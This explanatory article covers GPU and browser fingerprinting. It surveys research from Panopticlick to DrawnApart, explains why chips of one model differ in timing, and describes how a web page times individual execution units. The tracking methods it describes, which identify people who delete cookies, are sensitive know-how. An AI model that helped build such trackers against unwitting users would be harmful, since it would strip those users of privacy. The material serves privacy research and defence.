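# GPU fingerprinting through timing side channels and what it reveals about hardware identity

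## How devices are fingerprinted and how a GPU is built

GPU fingerprinting is the practice of recognising a computer, or the graphics chip inside it, by small measurable differences in how the chip behaves. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and data centres now also use them for other heavy arithmetic. If a university buys 23 identical desktop PCs and installs the same copy of Windows on each, a web page that collects their settings gets 23 identical lists. GPU fingerprinting tries to tell such machines apart by differences in their graphics chips.

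Manufacturing leaves slight physical differences between chips of the same design, and software can measure some of them as differences in speed.

A *fingerprint* is a set of measurements used to recognise a device. Websites can also recognise returning visitors with cookies, which are small files that a browser stores for a site and sends back on the next visit. Sites adopted fingerprinting largely because people delete cookies and browsers block many of them. A site takes the fingerprint measurements afresh on each visit, so there is nothing on the device to delete. Advertisers can use fingerprints to track people who have tried to avoid tracking, and banks can use them to check that a login comes from the customer's own laptop.

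*Individual identification* means telling one physical card from others of the same model. *GPU-type identification* means finding out only the GPU's model or generation. The *renderer string*, the text in which a browser reports its GPU and graphics software to a web page, reveals only the type. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues gathered data from 2,550 devices for *DrawnApart*, a 2026 paper on fingerprinting GPUs from web pages. More than 90 percent of the devices shared a renderer string with at least one other device, and 534 had the same one.

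To identify an individual card rather than just its type, researchers mostly rely on a *timing side channel*, which leaks information through how long an operation takes rather than through its result. Two cards can do the same sum and return the same answer, but one may take a few microseconds longer. Some timing channels leak what a GPU is computing. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one between GPUs in the same server. Fingerprinting instead relies on channels that reveal which GPU is doing the computing.

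Timings are noisy, so a classifier (a program that names the device from its measurements) will sometimes be wrong. Its accuracy should be compared with the *base rate*, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10 percent among ten PCs and 4.3 percent among 23. A classifier that is right 30 percent of the time among 23 PCs can't identify a PC reliably, but its accuracy is about seven times the base rate, so the timings carry some information about the individual machine.

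If a device gives the same fingerprint on every visit, an attacker can record it once and replay it. The usual remedy is *challenge and response*, in which the verifier sends a new, unpredictable task and compares the answer with what the real device should return. Replaying an old answer then fails, but an attacker may still succeed if they can work out the new answer some other way.

### Inside a GPU, and what a web page can reach

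A GPU consists of many *execution units*, parallel processing blocks that each do arithmetic and logic independently of the rest. Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and other makers call them shader cores. The number of units varies between GPUs. Intel's UHD Graphics 630, which is built into the Core i5-8500 processor, has 24, and the Mali-G72 in Samsung's Galaxy S9 phone has 18.

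A program passes a batch of work to the driver, the driver passes commands to the GPU, and hardware inside the GPU, not the program, normally decides which unit runs each task. The arrangement of that hardware differs between generations of the same brand. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), the earlier conference version of the 2026 paper, reports that Intel's third-generation integrated GPUs have a single arbiter that dispatches tasks to all the execution units, while the fourth generation has several arbiters in a hierarchy. Intel GPUs also have separate Advanced Math units for rarer operations such as trigonometric functions. There are fewer of these than execution units, so execution units that need to compute a sine at the same moment may have to compete for one.

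Two features of this design affect timing measurements. First, the central processor (CPU) and the GPU run asynchronously. The CPU sends its commands and continues without waiting for the GPU to finish, so timing only the sending step captures very little of the GPU's work. Second, a parallel job is complete only when its slowest unit finishes, so the total time of a batch can depend on one unit.

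A web page reaches the GPU through two programming interfaces in the browser, WebGL and the newer WebGPU. WebGL draws three-dimensional graphics on a *canvas*, an area of the page that scripts can paint on. The page supplies objects as lists of points in space, called vertices, and WebGL turns them into a flat image in stages. A small program called a *vertex shader* computes where each point belongs on the canvas, and a *fragment shader* later computes the colours. The page's author writes both shaders in GLSL, a C-like language, and the visitor's GPU runs them. WebGPU also offers compute shaders, which calculate without drawing anything.

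A website can therefore run arithmetic of its choosing on a visitor's GPU without asking permission. It cannot directly address a particular execution unit or read its speed, so it has to infer what it can from the finished image or from how long the work takes.

### Fingerprints from settings and from pictures

The simplest fingerprints involve no arithmetic at all. In 2010 Eckersley, in *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, measured how far ordinary browser settings identify people. Eckersley worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, which set up a test site called Panopticlick. The site recorded eight things about each visiting browser:

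- the browser's description of its own version and operating system
- the content types and languages it accepts
- whether it takes cookies
- the screen resolution
- the time zone
- the plugins and their versions
- the installed fonts
- whether some cookie-like forms of storage were available

No single item need be rare. The combination often is, because millions of people and software makers choose these settings independently of one another.

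In information theory, the *surprisal* of a fingerprint measures how identifying it is. If a fraction *p* of browsers has the fingerprint, its surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. A fingerprint shared by one browser in eight has a surprisal of three bits, and each further bit halves the number of candidates. The *entropy* of a fingerprinting method is the average surprisal over all browsers, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Eckersley tested 470,161 browsers and found an entropy of at least 18.1 bits, so a browser picked at random would share its fingerprint with at best one in 286,777 others. In the sample, 83.6 percent of browsers had a unique fingerprint.

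A sample of that size could show at most 18.8 bits, so 18.1 is close to the maximum, and Eckersley rightly gives it as a lower bound. The visitors were also not typical, because they had come to a privacy test from technology blogs. Uniqueness was lower in a 2025 paper by Berke, where about 60 percent of 8,400 US users were unique on 13 standard attributes, according to Lantern, an online collection of findings extracted from research papers.

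A fingerprint of this kind is *deterministic*. It stays the same until hardware, software or settings change, and then it changes abruptly. Among 8,833 people who returned to Panopticlick after more than a day, 37.4 percent had a fingerprint that had changed at least once, though the site may have encouraged them to experiment by telling them how unique they were. A simple rule of Eckersley's could often link the new fingerprint to the old one, and 99.1 percent of its guesses were correct. Later trackers such as FP-Stalker use machine learning to link fingerprints. Even a small change can break an exact match. In *CPU-Auth*, Swift (2024) installed one extra font, which changed the fingerprint from FingerprintJS, a widely used commercial service.

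Identically configured computers are harder to tell apart. At each of 2,585 internet addresses, Panopticlick saw a fingerprint return with alternating cookies (A, then B, then A again). The likely explanation was several cloned computers behind one firewall, such as office desktops that are all set up the same way. Settings cannot distinguish these computers because they are identical, but Eckersley suggested that hardware measurements often could.

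Having browsers draw pictures seemed to bring fingerprinting closer to the hardware. In 2012 Mowery and Shacham, in *Pixel Perfect*, had browsers draw on a canvas hidden from the visitor and read back the pixels. Five of their six tests drew a line of text. The other used WebGL to draw a curved surface of 200 polygons, covered with a detailed black-and-white test chart and lit by two simple lights. Each test took a fraction of a second.

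The pixels differ because browsers rely on the operating system's font code to draw text and on the graphics driver and GPU to draw three-dimensional scenes, and these vary in how they smooth edges and round colours. Mowery and Shacham paid some 300 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to run the tests. The 270 WebGL images that came back looked the same to the eye, but comparing them pixel by pixel revealed 50 different versions. Some differed only along the edges of polygons, others in the last bits of nearly every colour. The 294 participants who completed all six tests produced 116 distinct results, an entropy of 5.73 bits out of a possible 8.2 for a sample of that size. When *Rendered Private* appeared in 2019, browser makers and researchers still had no explanation of exactly how the same GLSL program produces different pixels on different machines.

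The pictures did not identify individual cards, though. Most cards gave exactly the same pixels as other cards of their model, and several related Intel models fell into one group. Mowery and Shacham also ran the tests on five lab computers with the same hardware and software, and all five produced identical images. Chips of the same design running the same driver are supposed to compute the same output, so a picture can help identify the type of GPU and its software but not the individual card. The same experiment shows that browser makers already regarded the GPU type as sensitive. In 2012 Safari would report a string such as "AMD Radeon HD 6490M OpenGL Engine", while Chrome reported only "WebKit WebGL".

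### Fingerprints from clocks

An older method, unrelated to browsers, could tell some identical computers apart. In *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (2005), Kohno, Broido and Claffy identified machines over the internet by their clock errors. Every computer clock runs slightly fast or slow. Its *offset* is the difference between the time it shows and the true time, and its *skew* is the rate at which the offset grows, measured in microseconds per second or parts per million (ppm). A clock with a skew of 50 ppm gains a little over four seconds a day.

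The observer needs readings of the distant clock, and internet traffic often supplies them. Under a common option of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each packet includes a timestamp from the sender's clock. Let packet *i* arrive at time *tᵢ* by the observer's clock, with timestamp *Tᵢ*, and let the sender's clock tick *f* times a second. The offset that has built up since the first packet is

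*yᵢ* = (*Tᵢ* − *T*₁)/*f* − (*tᵢ* − *t*₁).

When plotted against time, these offsets lie roughly along a straight line whose slope is the skew. Packet delays scatter the points to one side of the line, because a delay can make a timestamp look late but never early. Kohno and colleagues therefore fitted the line that lies above every point while keeping the mean vertical distance to the points as small as possible, rather than averaging through the points.

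Kohno and colleagues applied this for 38 days to 69 seemingly identical Windows XP machines in a student computer room. Daily estimates for a single PC typically stayed within a range of less than 1 ppm, while skews across the room ran from about −6 to 49 ppm. They could easily tell some of the machines apart by slope alone, but others had skews too close together to separate. On a backbone link carrying all sorts of traffic, a passive observer could learn at least six bits about a device, enough to narrow it down to about one in 64. They stated explicitly that this does not identify a device uniquely, as a serial number would. The skew did stay stable across locations and connection types. One laptop's estimates varied by only 0.67 ppm when measured on both coasts of North America over wired, wireless and dial-up connections.

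Kohno and colleagues did not settle why clocks have skews. The usual explanation is that no two of the quartz crystals that set the clocks' pace oscillate at exactly the same frequency.

Measuring a clock's skew requires a second clock as a reference. In the network method, that clock is at the far end of a connection with unpredictable delays, and averaging these out takes many packets and a lot of time. Nakibly, Shelef and Yudilevich (2015), in *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5*, noted that a computer already contains two clocks, one pacing the CPU and one pacing the GPU, and that a web page might compare them locally. They distinguished *explicit* hardware features, such as a GPU's rated clock frequency, which differ between models, from *implicit* features, such as the skew of that clock, which come from manufacturing inconsistencies and differ between units of the same model.

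JavaScript can't read the GPU's clock, so researchers counted frames. Their page drew animated scenes at three levels of complexity for 15 seconds each and recorded how many frames the GPU finished in every five-second interval, timed by the CPU's clock. The scenes had to be demanding because browsers draw at most about 60 frames a second, and the frame count doesn't measure the real speed of a GPU that easily reaches this limit. On 130 assorted desktops and laptops, the easiest scene gave 2.8 bits of entropy and the hardest gave 5.14.

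That result mixes explicit features, implicit features and software. The more telling trial used nine desktop PCs of the same model with the same Nvidia Quadro 600 card, operating system and browser. In the hardest scene they rendered 177, 182, 190, 195, 200, 232, 234, 236 and 249 frames, and each PC gave consistent figures when the test was repeated. The fastest rendered 40 percent more frames than the slowest. Clock skew amounts to only some thousandths of a percent, so it cannot explain that gap, and Nakibly and colleagues concluded that GPUs of one model must differ in other ways as well. They did not establish what those differences were, and with nine machines the trial was only an encouraging sign. Repeated measurements of a single computer could differ by five frames, so the frame count could not safely distinguish the PCs at 232, 234 and 236. Because the count is one total for the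 entire GPU, it also hides any pattern among the individual execution units.

Three years later, Sanchez-Rola, Santos and Balzarotti (2018), in *Clock Around the Clock*, applied the same idea of comparing two clocks in one machine to the CPU. Salo had earlier compared the CPU's clock with the sound card's, but that method took about an hour per machine, needed code tuned to the particular processor, and still failed to identify all of its 38 computers. The 2018 method takes only milliseconds. Its program records the time before and after calling an ordinary function. The function runs at the pace of the CPU's clock, while the time of day comes from a separate clock, so a small mismatch between the two accumulates over the thousands of instructions in the call. The function has to be long enough for the mismatch to show but short enough that the operating system rarely interrupts it. Sanchez-Rola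 and colleagues chose a random number generator because nearly every system has one.

A single timing is too unreliable to serve as a fingerprint because other programs compete for the processor, data may or may not be in fast memory, and the chip changes its frequency to save power. The program therefore times the function with a range of inputs, repeats the whole series many times, and uses the resulting table of times as the fingerprint. A C version running directly on the machine told apart every computer in a large set with identical hardware and software. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues then rewrote it in JavaScript and reported that it outperformed other web fingerprints on identical machines. Instead of timing, *FPHammer* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used the positions at which bits in a memory chip flip under rapid repeated access.

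### The earlier web methods on identical PCs

By 2018, at least one published method was claimed to distinguish identical computers from within a web page. Laor and colleagues tested that claim, along with two attribute-collecting tools, on four sets of desktop PCs. The PCs in each set came from a single order, had the same operating system image and stood in the same temperature-controlled lab. The attribute-collecting tools were UniqueMachine, a 2017 research tool that computes a changeable "browser fingerprint" and a supposedly more permanent "computer fingerprint", and the paid version of FingerprintJS. The third method was Clock Around the Clock in its JavaScript form. The 2026 paper by Laor and colleagues reports the results as accuracies.

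| Processor in the set | PCs | Base rate | UniqueMachine | FingerprintJS | Clock Around the Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i5-3470 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | not tested |
| Intel i5-4590 | 23 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Intel i5-8500 | 15 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | not tested |
| Intel i5-10500 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | not tested |

UniqueMachine scored exactly the base rate on all four sets because it gave every PC in a set the same computer fingerprint. It also failed to distinguish two types of GPU, giving the same fingerprint to the i5-4590 machines, which use Intel's integrated graphics, and the i5-10500 machines, which use a separate Nvidia GTX 1650 card.

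FingerprintJS told the PCs apart less well than its two scores of 20 percent suggest. In the first set, it gave nine PCs one fingerprint and the tenth another. In the i5-8500 set, it formed two groups of seven and left one PC by itself. PCs within a group can only be identified by guessing, which gets one PC per group right on average. In a group of seven, for example, each PC has a one in seven chance of being identified correctly. The accuracy is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of PCs, or 2/10 in the first set and 3/15 in the i5-8500 set. The cause of the differences between groups is unknown. It could as easily be an update or a setting as something in the chip, and a service that collects attributes would detect an update or a setting much more readily.

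Clock Around the Clock failed for a different reason. Laor and colleagues followed the published method on the 23 i5-4590 machines, calling the random-number generator 1,000 times for each of 50 input sizes and keeping the most common time for each size. Every measurement was either zero or five microseconds, plus a little randomness. Since July 2018, Chrome has deliberately reduced the precision of the clock available to web pages, as part of the response to Spectre, a family of attacks that use precise timing to read secrets out of a processor. The PCs' clocks may well have differed as much as before, but the page's clock was too coarse to measure the differences. The result is not evidence against the 2018 experiments in C, which do not go through a browser.

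Swift timed the same kind of random-number call in the browser, but in blocks of 1,000, which take about ten milliseconds, long enough for a coarse timer to measure. Meanwhile, a second program alternately loaded and rested the CPU so that it kept changing speed. The data came from visitors' various devices, only 225 of which supplied more than one measurement, so they cannot show whether the method tells identical machines apart. DrawnApart, which times the GPU's execution units instead of the CPU, reached between 55.5 and 95.8 percent accuracy on the four sets in the table.

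## Why GPUs of the same model differ in speed

DrawnApart could often pick out one PC from a set with identical settings, so something about each machine affected its timings. Laor and colleagues declare the physical causes out of scope because their method requires only lasting differences. Other researchers have measured several sources of speed differences between GPUs of the same model, mostly on Nvidia's data-centre chips. Some lie in the chip itself, while others depend on its power limit and cooling.

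### Transistors, wires and physically unclonable functions

No factory can make two transistors exactly alike, and a large GPU contains tens of billions of them. Small differences in a transistor's dimensions or a wire's width change how long a signal takes to pass through.

Some security circuits use these delays to identify a device. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit behaviour that serves as a device's identity because it is set by manufacturing variation and is hard to copy. In an arbiter PUF, two signals start at the same moment and race along two paths of the same nominal length. The paths run through a row of switches, and each switch either keeps the signals on their own sides or swaps them, depending on its bit in an input string called the challenge. At the far end, a small circuit called the arbiter outputs 1 if the upper signal arrives first and 0 if the lower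 one does.

Let *Dᵢ* be the upper signal's lead after switch *i*. Then

*Dᵢ* = *sᵢDᵢ*₋₁ + *dᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is +1 if the switch keeps the signals straight and −1 if it crosses them, and *dᵢ* is the small delay difference that the switch itself adds in that setting. The output depends only on the sign of the final lead. The designer intends every *dᵢ* to be zero, so manufacturing decides the winner, and another copy of the circuit will answer many challenges differently. With 64 switches there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges. The circuit is not perfectly reliable, because noise can reverse a close race. Nor is it impossible to imitate, because the delays combine by such a simple rule that an attacker with enough recorded answers can estimate them.

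Laor and colleagues used the arbiter PUF as their model, replacing wire delays with the speeds of execution units. The analogy is loose because most logic in a GPU advances in step with a clock, which the manufacturer sets slow enough for the slowest signal to arrive before the next tick. A signal that arrives slightly earlier or later, but still before that tick, doesn't change how long a calculation takes. Variation between transistors can therefore affect the calculation time only indirectly, for example by changing the clock frequency.

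Other PUFs identify chips by patterns in data rather than by races. A cell of static memory, the kind in processor caches, settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and slight mismatches between its transistors favour one or the other. The pattern over thousands of cells can identify a chip. GPUs contain plenty of such memory, but a program has to read the cells before anything else writes to them, and a web page cannot do that. G-PUF, which Forlin and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on error signatures, the errors characteristic of a particular GPU. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites it as evidence that GPUs of one model are not perfectly identical. Both kinds of pattern support the idea that chips are individual, but they don't explain differences in speed.

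### Units disabled at the factory

A second difference between chips is deliberate. Nvidia's GH100 design has 144 execution units, or SMs, but the H100 sold for servers has only 132 in working order. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, explain why. At a density of 0.15 defects per square centimetre, a chip of this size has about one defect on average. A standard formula for the share of chips with no defects is

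*Y* = (*α*/(*α* + *λ*))^*α*,

where *λ* is the average number of defects per chip and *α* describes how unevenly they fall, with small values meaning that a few chips have most of them. For *λ* = 1.05 and *α* = 2, only 43 percent of chips would be perfect. Rather than throw the rest away, the maker switches off the defective parts, then switches off some good ones too until every chip offers the same number. Engineers call this *floorsweeping*.

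Nvidia arranges SMs in pairs, and up to nine pairs form a graphics processing cluster (GPC). The H100 has lost six of its 72 pairs. There are about 156 million ways to choose six pairs from 72, so the layout could in principle carry up to 27 bits of identity. The layouts that actually occur are much less varied than that, at least by one coarse measure. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, mapped 28 H200s, which use the same chip design and also have 132 SMs:

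| SMs in each of the eight GPCs | H200s with this pattern |
|---|---|
| six with 16, two with 18 | 23 |
| one with 12, three with 16, four with 18 | 3 |
| one with 14, four with 16, three with 18 | 1 |
| one with 10, two with 16, five with 18 | 1 |

The entropy of this sample is only 0.92 bits. However, the counts don't show which pair within a GPC is missing, so two chips in the same row may still have different layouts.

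Nvidia does not publish the layout of individual chips, so Fan and colleagues inferred it. They first ran groups of tasks that the hardware always places within one GPC and noted which SM numbers appeared together. This identified the GPC of 124 of the 132 SMs. They then ran each remaining pair alongside the SMs of each GPC in turn, reading from the shared cache. SMs in one GPC compete for the same connection to the cache, so a pair that added unusually little traffic belonged to that GPC. The procedure takes less than a minute per card, and its results matched those of a debugging tool on every card they checked.

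Floorsweeping could affect a timing fingerprint even if all the remaining transistors were perfect. The chip renumbers its remaining SMs without gaps, so SM 40 on one card may be in a different place from SM 40 on another. A program that times SMs in numerical order would then record different patterns on the two cards. Fan and colleagues found that ignoring the layout when dividing up a GPU could change performance by a factor of up to 1.33.

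### Distance to the shared cache

An SM's location affects its speed because all SMs share one large cache, called L2, which is divided into slices spread over the chip. In *Uncovering Real GPU NoC Characteristics* (2024), Jin, Rocca and colleagues timed the round trip from each SM to each slice on three generations of Nvidia GPU. For each measurement, a single thread on the SM read one item from the slice, and the SM's clock counter timed the read. Only one request was under way at a time, so no request had to wait for another.

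On the V100, round trips took between 175 and 248 clock cycles, with an average of about 212. Latencies varied across the slices in almost the same way for two SMs in the same GPC, with a correlation of 0.998, but the correlation between one of them and an SM elsewhere on the chip was −0.365. The average over all slices hardly differed between GPCs, so a program that measured only averages would miss most of the pattern.

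On larger chips, access time also depends on whether the data is in the near or far half of the cache. The A100's cache has two halves, and reaching the far one took about 400 cycles. On the newer B200, Fan and colleagues measured 364 cycles for the near half and 725 for the far half. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) reports that crossing between the halves on the H20 adds an almost uniform delay and leaves the relative distances unchanged.

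Every V100 has near and far slices by design, so unequal latency alone identifies a type of GPU rather than an individual card. Timing can distinguish two cards of the same model only if their latency patterns differ.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, found such a difference. They measured the latency from all 142 SMs of an L40 to 256 places in its cache, one SM at a time. It ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, while repeated measurements typically varied by only 0.006 cycles. A simple sum described most of the pattern:

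*L* = *μ* + *a* + *b*,

where *μ* is the overall average, *a* depends only on the SM and *b* only on the place in the cache. This accounted for 87 percent of the variation. On a second L40 the average was almost the same, 277.8 cycles against 277.5, but the correlation between the two cards' maps was only 0.63. A classifier told the cards apart every time, even after Alpay and Başaran had removed the difference in averages.

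They suggest that manufacturing variation and different disabled SMs together cause the difference, but did not test this. The disabled SMs seem the more likely cause. A slightly slow transistor should not change latency in clock cycles, but a disabled SM pair shifts the numbering of the SMs after it. If that is the whole explanation, the fingerprint could hold much less information than a map of 142 latencies appears to. The L40 has one of its 72 SM pairs disabled, which allows 72 layouts, or about six bits of information. Shifting one card's map to undo the renumbering and comparing it again with the other's would show how much difference remains. The two cards were also in different hosts with different drivers, and a driver may affect where the test data is placed in the cache.

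### Power limits and temperature

Whole cards also differ in speed. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) collected more than 18,800 hours of data from five large computing clusters, covering over 90 percent of the GPUs in them. Their main test multiplied two large matrices 100 times on each card. They defined variation as the range of running times, excluding outliers, divided by the median.

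| Cluster | GPU model | GPUs in cluster | Cooling | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Nvidia V100 | 27,648 | water | 8% |
| Longhorn | Nvidia V100 | 416 | air | 9% |
| Vortex | Nvidia V100 | 216 | water | 9% |
| Frontera | Nvidia RTX 5000 | 360 | mineral oil | 5% |
| Corona | AMD MI60 | 328 | air | 7% |

Repeated runs on the same V100 varied far less than the 8 percent spread between cards, typically by 0.12 percent on Summit and 0.44 percent on Longhorn. On Corona's AMD cards, the typical variation between runs was 6 percent. Dividing the 8 percent spread by 0.12 percent gives about 67 distinguishable speeds, far too few to identify one card among Summit's 27,648.

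Most of the variation came from differences in clock frequency. Each GPU has a power limit, 300 watts for the V100, and lowers its own frequency and voltage to stay within it. Sinha and colleagues tracked two V100s on Vortex that had the same average temperature, 44°C, and drew almost the same power. One reached the limit at a lower frequency and settled at 1,327 MHz, while the other ran at 1,440 MHz and finished each multiplication 8 percent sooner. Manufacturing variation can affect speed here because a chip that needs more power for the same work has to run more slowly. The researchers measured the difference in frequency but inferred that manufacturing caused it. The inference is well supported, because the same cards were slow week after week.

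Temperature mattered less. Cards above 78°C on air-cooled Longhorn tended to be slow, but on water-cooled Vortex temperature and running time had almost no correlation. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures but not the range of speeds. A card's surroundings can still slow it down even if the card itself is good. Two cards on Frontera took over a second longer per multiplication than the median, and the operators investigated the pump that stirs the oil in that cabinet.

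The variation also depends on the task. It was about 1 percent for two programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory and seldom reach the power limit, and 22 percent for training an image-recognition network on four GPUs at once. Halving the power limit on a smaller group of V100s raised the variation in matrix multiplication from 9 to 18 percent.

### Card, driver or host?

Laor and colleagues showed DrawnApart to a committee of WebGL experts, who suggested that it detects differences in either power consumption or how chips respond to temperature. The cluster measurements make the power explanation plausible but don't confirm it. Each matrix multiplication kept a whole GPU busy for about two seconds, whereas DrawnApart's tasks are short and load only a few execution units heavily. If these tasks never bring the GPU to its power limit, the limit cannot explain their timings.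 A lower clock would also slow all the units that share it by the same proportion, making the card slower overall without changing the pattern among its units. It is also unclear whether disabled units are responsible, because the layout studies examined large Nvidia chips, while most of DrawnApart's PCs used Intel's integrated graphics.

Software also affects the timings. A classifier trained on one major version of Chrome identified devices with about 90 percent accuracy on that version but only about 60 percent on the next. Laor and colleagues describe DrawnApart as fingerprinting the "GPU stack", which includes the driver and browser. Their PCs had the same operating system image but may still have differed in mainboards, power supplies, cooling or background activity. A fingerprint may therefore identify a card together with its host and settings. This makes little difference to a website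 tracking a PC whose card stays in place, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to recognise a chip after it has moved to another server. Tee and Happel list transport among the conditions under which their H200 fingerprint still needs testing.

According to Laor and colleagues, testing the experts' hypotheses would take design knowledge that only manufacturers have. Testing whether the fingerprint follows the card is much easier. Their set of ten PCs with separate GTX 1650 cards would suit this test because DrawnApart was most accurate on them. A researcher would train the classifier, move every card to a different PC, and collect new traces. If the classifier matches the new traces to each card's original PC, the fingerprint belongs to the card; if it matches them to the card's current PC, the fingerprint belongs to the host. Accuracy near the 10 percent base rate for both the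 original and current PCs would mean that the fingerprint depends on the combination of card and host, or that handling the card had destroyed it. To check for damage from handling, the researcher should first remove some cards and reinstall them in the same PCs, especially because a restart alone can change a fingerprint.

Further versions of the experiment could narrow down the cause. Installing a different driver on the same machine would show how much the software contributes. Fixing the clock frequency would remove most of the effect of power management, so any remaining pattern would have to have another cause. Researchers could also compare data-centre GPUs with the same disabled SMs. If their fingerprints still differed in the same host, with the same driver and a fixed clock, disabled units could not be the reason, and manufacturing variation would be the most likely cause.

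## Timing one execution unit at a time from a web page

To compare execution units, DrawnApart has to time them separately, but a web page can submit and time only whole drawings. Laor and colleagues made the total time depend mainly on one small part of the drawing, whereas Nakibly and colleagues used only a single frame count for the entire GPU.

### Making one point slow

The page first tells WebGL to draw several points with a single command. It uses points because each has only one vertex, so the later stages of drawing add little to the time. The GPU runs the page's vertex shader once per point to place it, and different execution units can run the shader for different points at the same time.

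The GPU runs the same shader program for every point. The program receives the current point's index from the hardware and the index of the point to slow down from the page. If the two indices differ, the shader returns a hard-coded position, which takes almost no time. If they match, it runs a long calculation, the *stall function*, and uses the result as the position. Using the result presumably stops the compiler from deleting the calculation. The unit with the slow point finishes long after the others, so the drawing's total time is roughly the time that unit needs for the stall function.

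The page records the time, moves the stall to the next point and draws again. After the last point, it sends the list of times to the server as the trace, and the fingerprint does not use the picture.

Before training any classifier, Laor and colleagues plotted 50 traces from each of two PCs with the same Intel processor. Each trace had 176 measurements, 11 for each of 16 points, and single drawings took up to 90 milliseconds. The first half of the trace was much faster than the second. This difference probably reflects the GPU's design and would help identify the model, not the individual chip. But each PC's traces also had a finer pattern that recurred from run to run and differed from the other PC's clearly enough to see by eye.

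Such a pattern can recur only if the GPU assigns points to units predictably. Point 5, for example, must go to the same unit on every run, including on the visitor's next visit, though the page never identifies that unit and doesn't need to. The assignment appeared to follow a fixed order, but the evidence is indirect, and Laor and colleagues list this as a hypothesis in their conference slides. The recurring patterns support it, because random assignment would have scrambled them.

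They do not show that every point has a unit to itself. Intel's HD Graphics 2500, the GPU in those two PCs, has only six execution units, so some of the 16 points must have shared a unit. On a UHD Graphics 630, which has 24 units, a drawing of ten points leaves at least 14 units without a point. "One unit at a time" is therefore a simplification. The method requires each point to go to the same part of the GPU every time.

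### An invented example with four units

Suppose two PCs, A and B, each have a GPU with four execution units, and point 1 always goes to unit 1, point 2 to unit 2, and so on. The stall function takes about five milliseconds. These figures are invented and leave out the fixed overhead of each drawing.

| Slow point | Time on PC A | Time on PC B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 ms | 5.06 ms |
| 2 | 5.03 ms | 4.97 ms |
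| 3 | 4.98 ms | 5.02 ms |
| 4 | 5.06 ms | 5.01 ms |
| all four | 5.06 ms | 5.06 ms |

A test that loads the whole GPU cannot distinguish the two PCs, because it takes as long as the slowest unit, which is 5.06 milliseconds on both. Timing the units one at a time produces traces that differ between the PCs by at least 0.04 milliseconds at every point.

How reliably the page can tell the two PCs apart depends on the measurement noise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds, a classifier that knows both patterns will misidentify the PC less than 1 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds, it will be wrong about 30 percent of the time. The page could average 25 traces to bring the standard deviation back down to 0.02 milliseconds, but this would take 25 times as long.

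If the GPU shuffles the points among its units before each run, PC A's four times could appear in any order. The page could still sort them, but the sorted lists would be 4.98, 5.00, 5.03 and 5.06 milliseconds for PC A and 4.97, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.06 for PC B, a difference of at most 0.01 milliseconds at each position. The shuffling removes the original order of the times, which was most of what distinguished the two PCs.

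### Why ten points give 1,024 measurements

Laor and colleagues also tried slowing several points at once. The page supplies a number whose binary digits indicate which points to stall. The shader looks up the digit for its own point and runs the stall function if that digit is 1. With ten points, for example, the number 5 (0000000101 in binary) stalls the first and third. Ten points allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including the one with no stalled points, and a trace contains one measurement of each combination.

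If the units never interfered with one another, these extra combinations would add no information. Each drawing would take as long as the slowest of its stalled points, so the ten drawings with a single stalled point would be enough to predict all 1,024 times. The slowest point would determine the time in 512 combinations, the next slowest in 256, and so on down to the fastest in only one. These repeated measurements would reduce noise, but mostly for the slower points.

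New information comes from *contention*, the delay when units compete for something they share. In the invented example, stalling points 1 and 3 on PC A should take 5.00 milliseconds. If units 1 and 3 had to take turns on a shared circuit, stalling both points might take 5.40. Laor and colleagues ran all the combinations to capture such delays as well as individual units' speeds.

The number of combinations doubles with every added point. On volunteers' computers, the 1,024 drawings for 10 points took a median of 1.6 seconds. At that rate, 20 points would take about 27 minutes.

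### Three ways to time a drawing

Since the CPU doesn't wait for the GPU, timing the drawing command alone is not enough. Laor and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the drawing itself.

With the *onscreen* timer, the page draws on an ordinary canvas, asks the browser to call a function once each drawing is complete, and measures the time between calls. This works in all the major browsers, according to AmIUnique's *Explaining DrawnApart, a remote GPU fingerprinting technique*, an article on a site where volunteers can test their browser fingerprints. The usual limit of 60 frames a second means a drawing has to last at least 16 milliseconds before differences become measurable, so the page must use a heavy stall function and make few drawings. The PCs took a median of 1.7 to 11.2 seconds to produce a trace of 100 drawings, depending on the model and the stall function. The page can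 make the canvas invisible, but visitors may notice their browser slowing down.

The *offscreen* timer uses a background thread to draw on a canvas that is not part of the visible page. After each drawing command, the script requests the finished picture as a file. The browser cannot supply it until the GPU has completed all its outstanding work, so the time taken by this request includes the drawing. There is no frame limit, so drawings can be as short as a millisecond or two, and the visitor's browser stays responsive. However, the measurement also includes the time spent converting the picture and passing messages between the CPU and GPU sides of the browser, which both add noise. In 2022 Chrome supported this kind of canvas, but Firefox users had to enable it in a hidden setting.

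Accuracy levelled off after about two seconds of measurement with either timer. In that time the onscreen version made about 80 drawings and the offscreen version 1,024.

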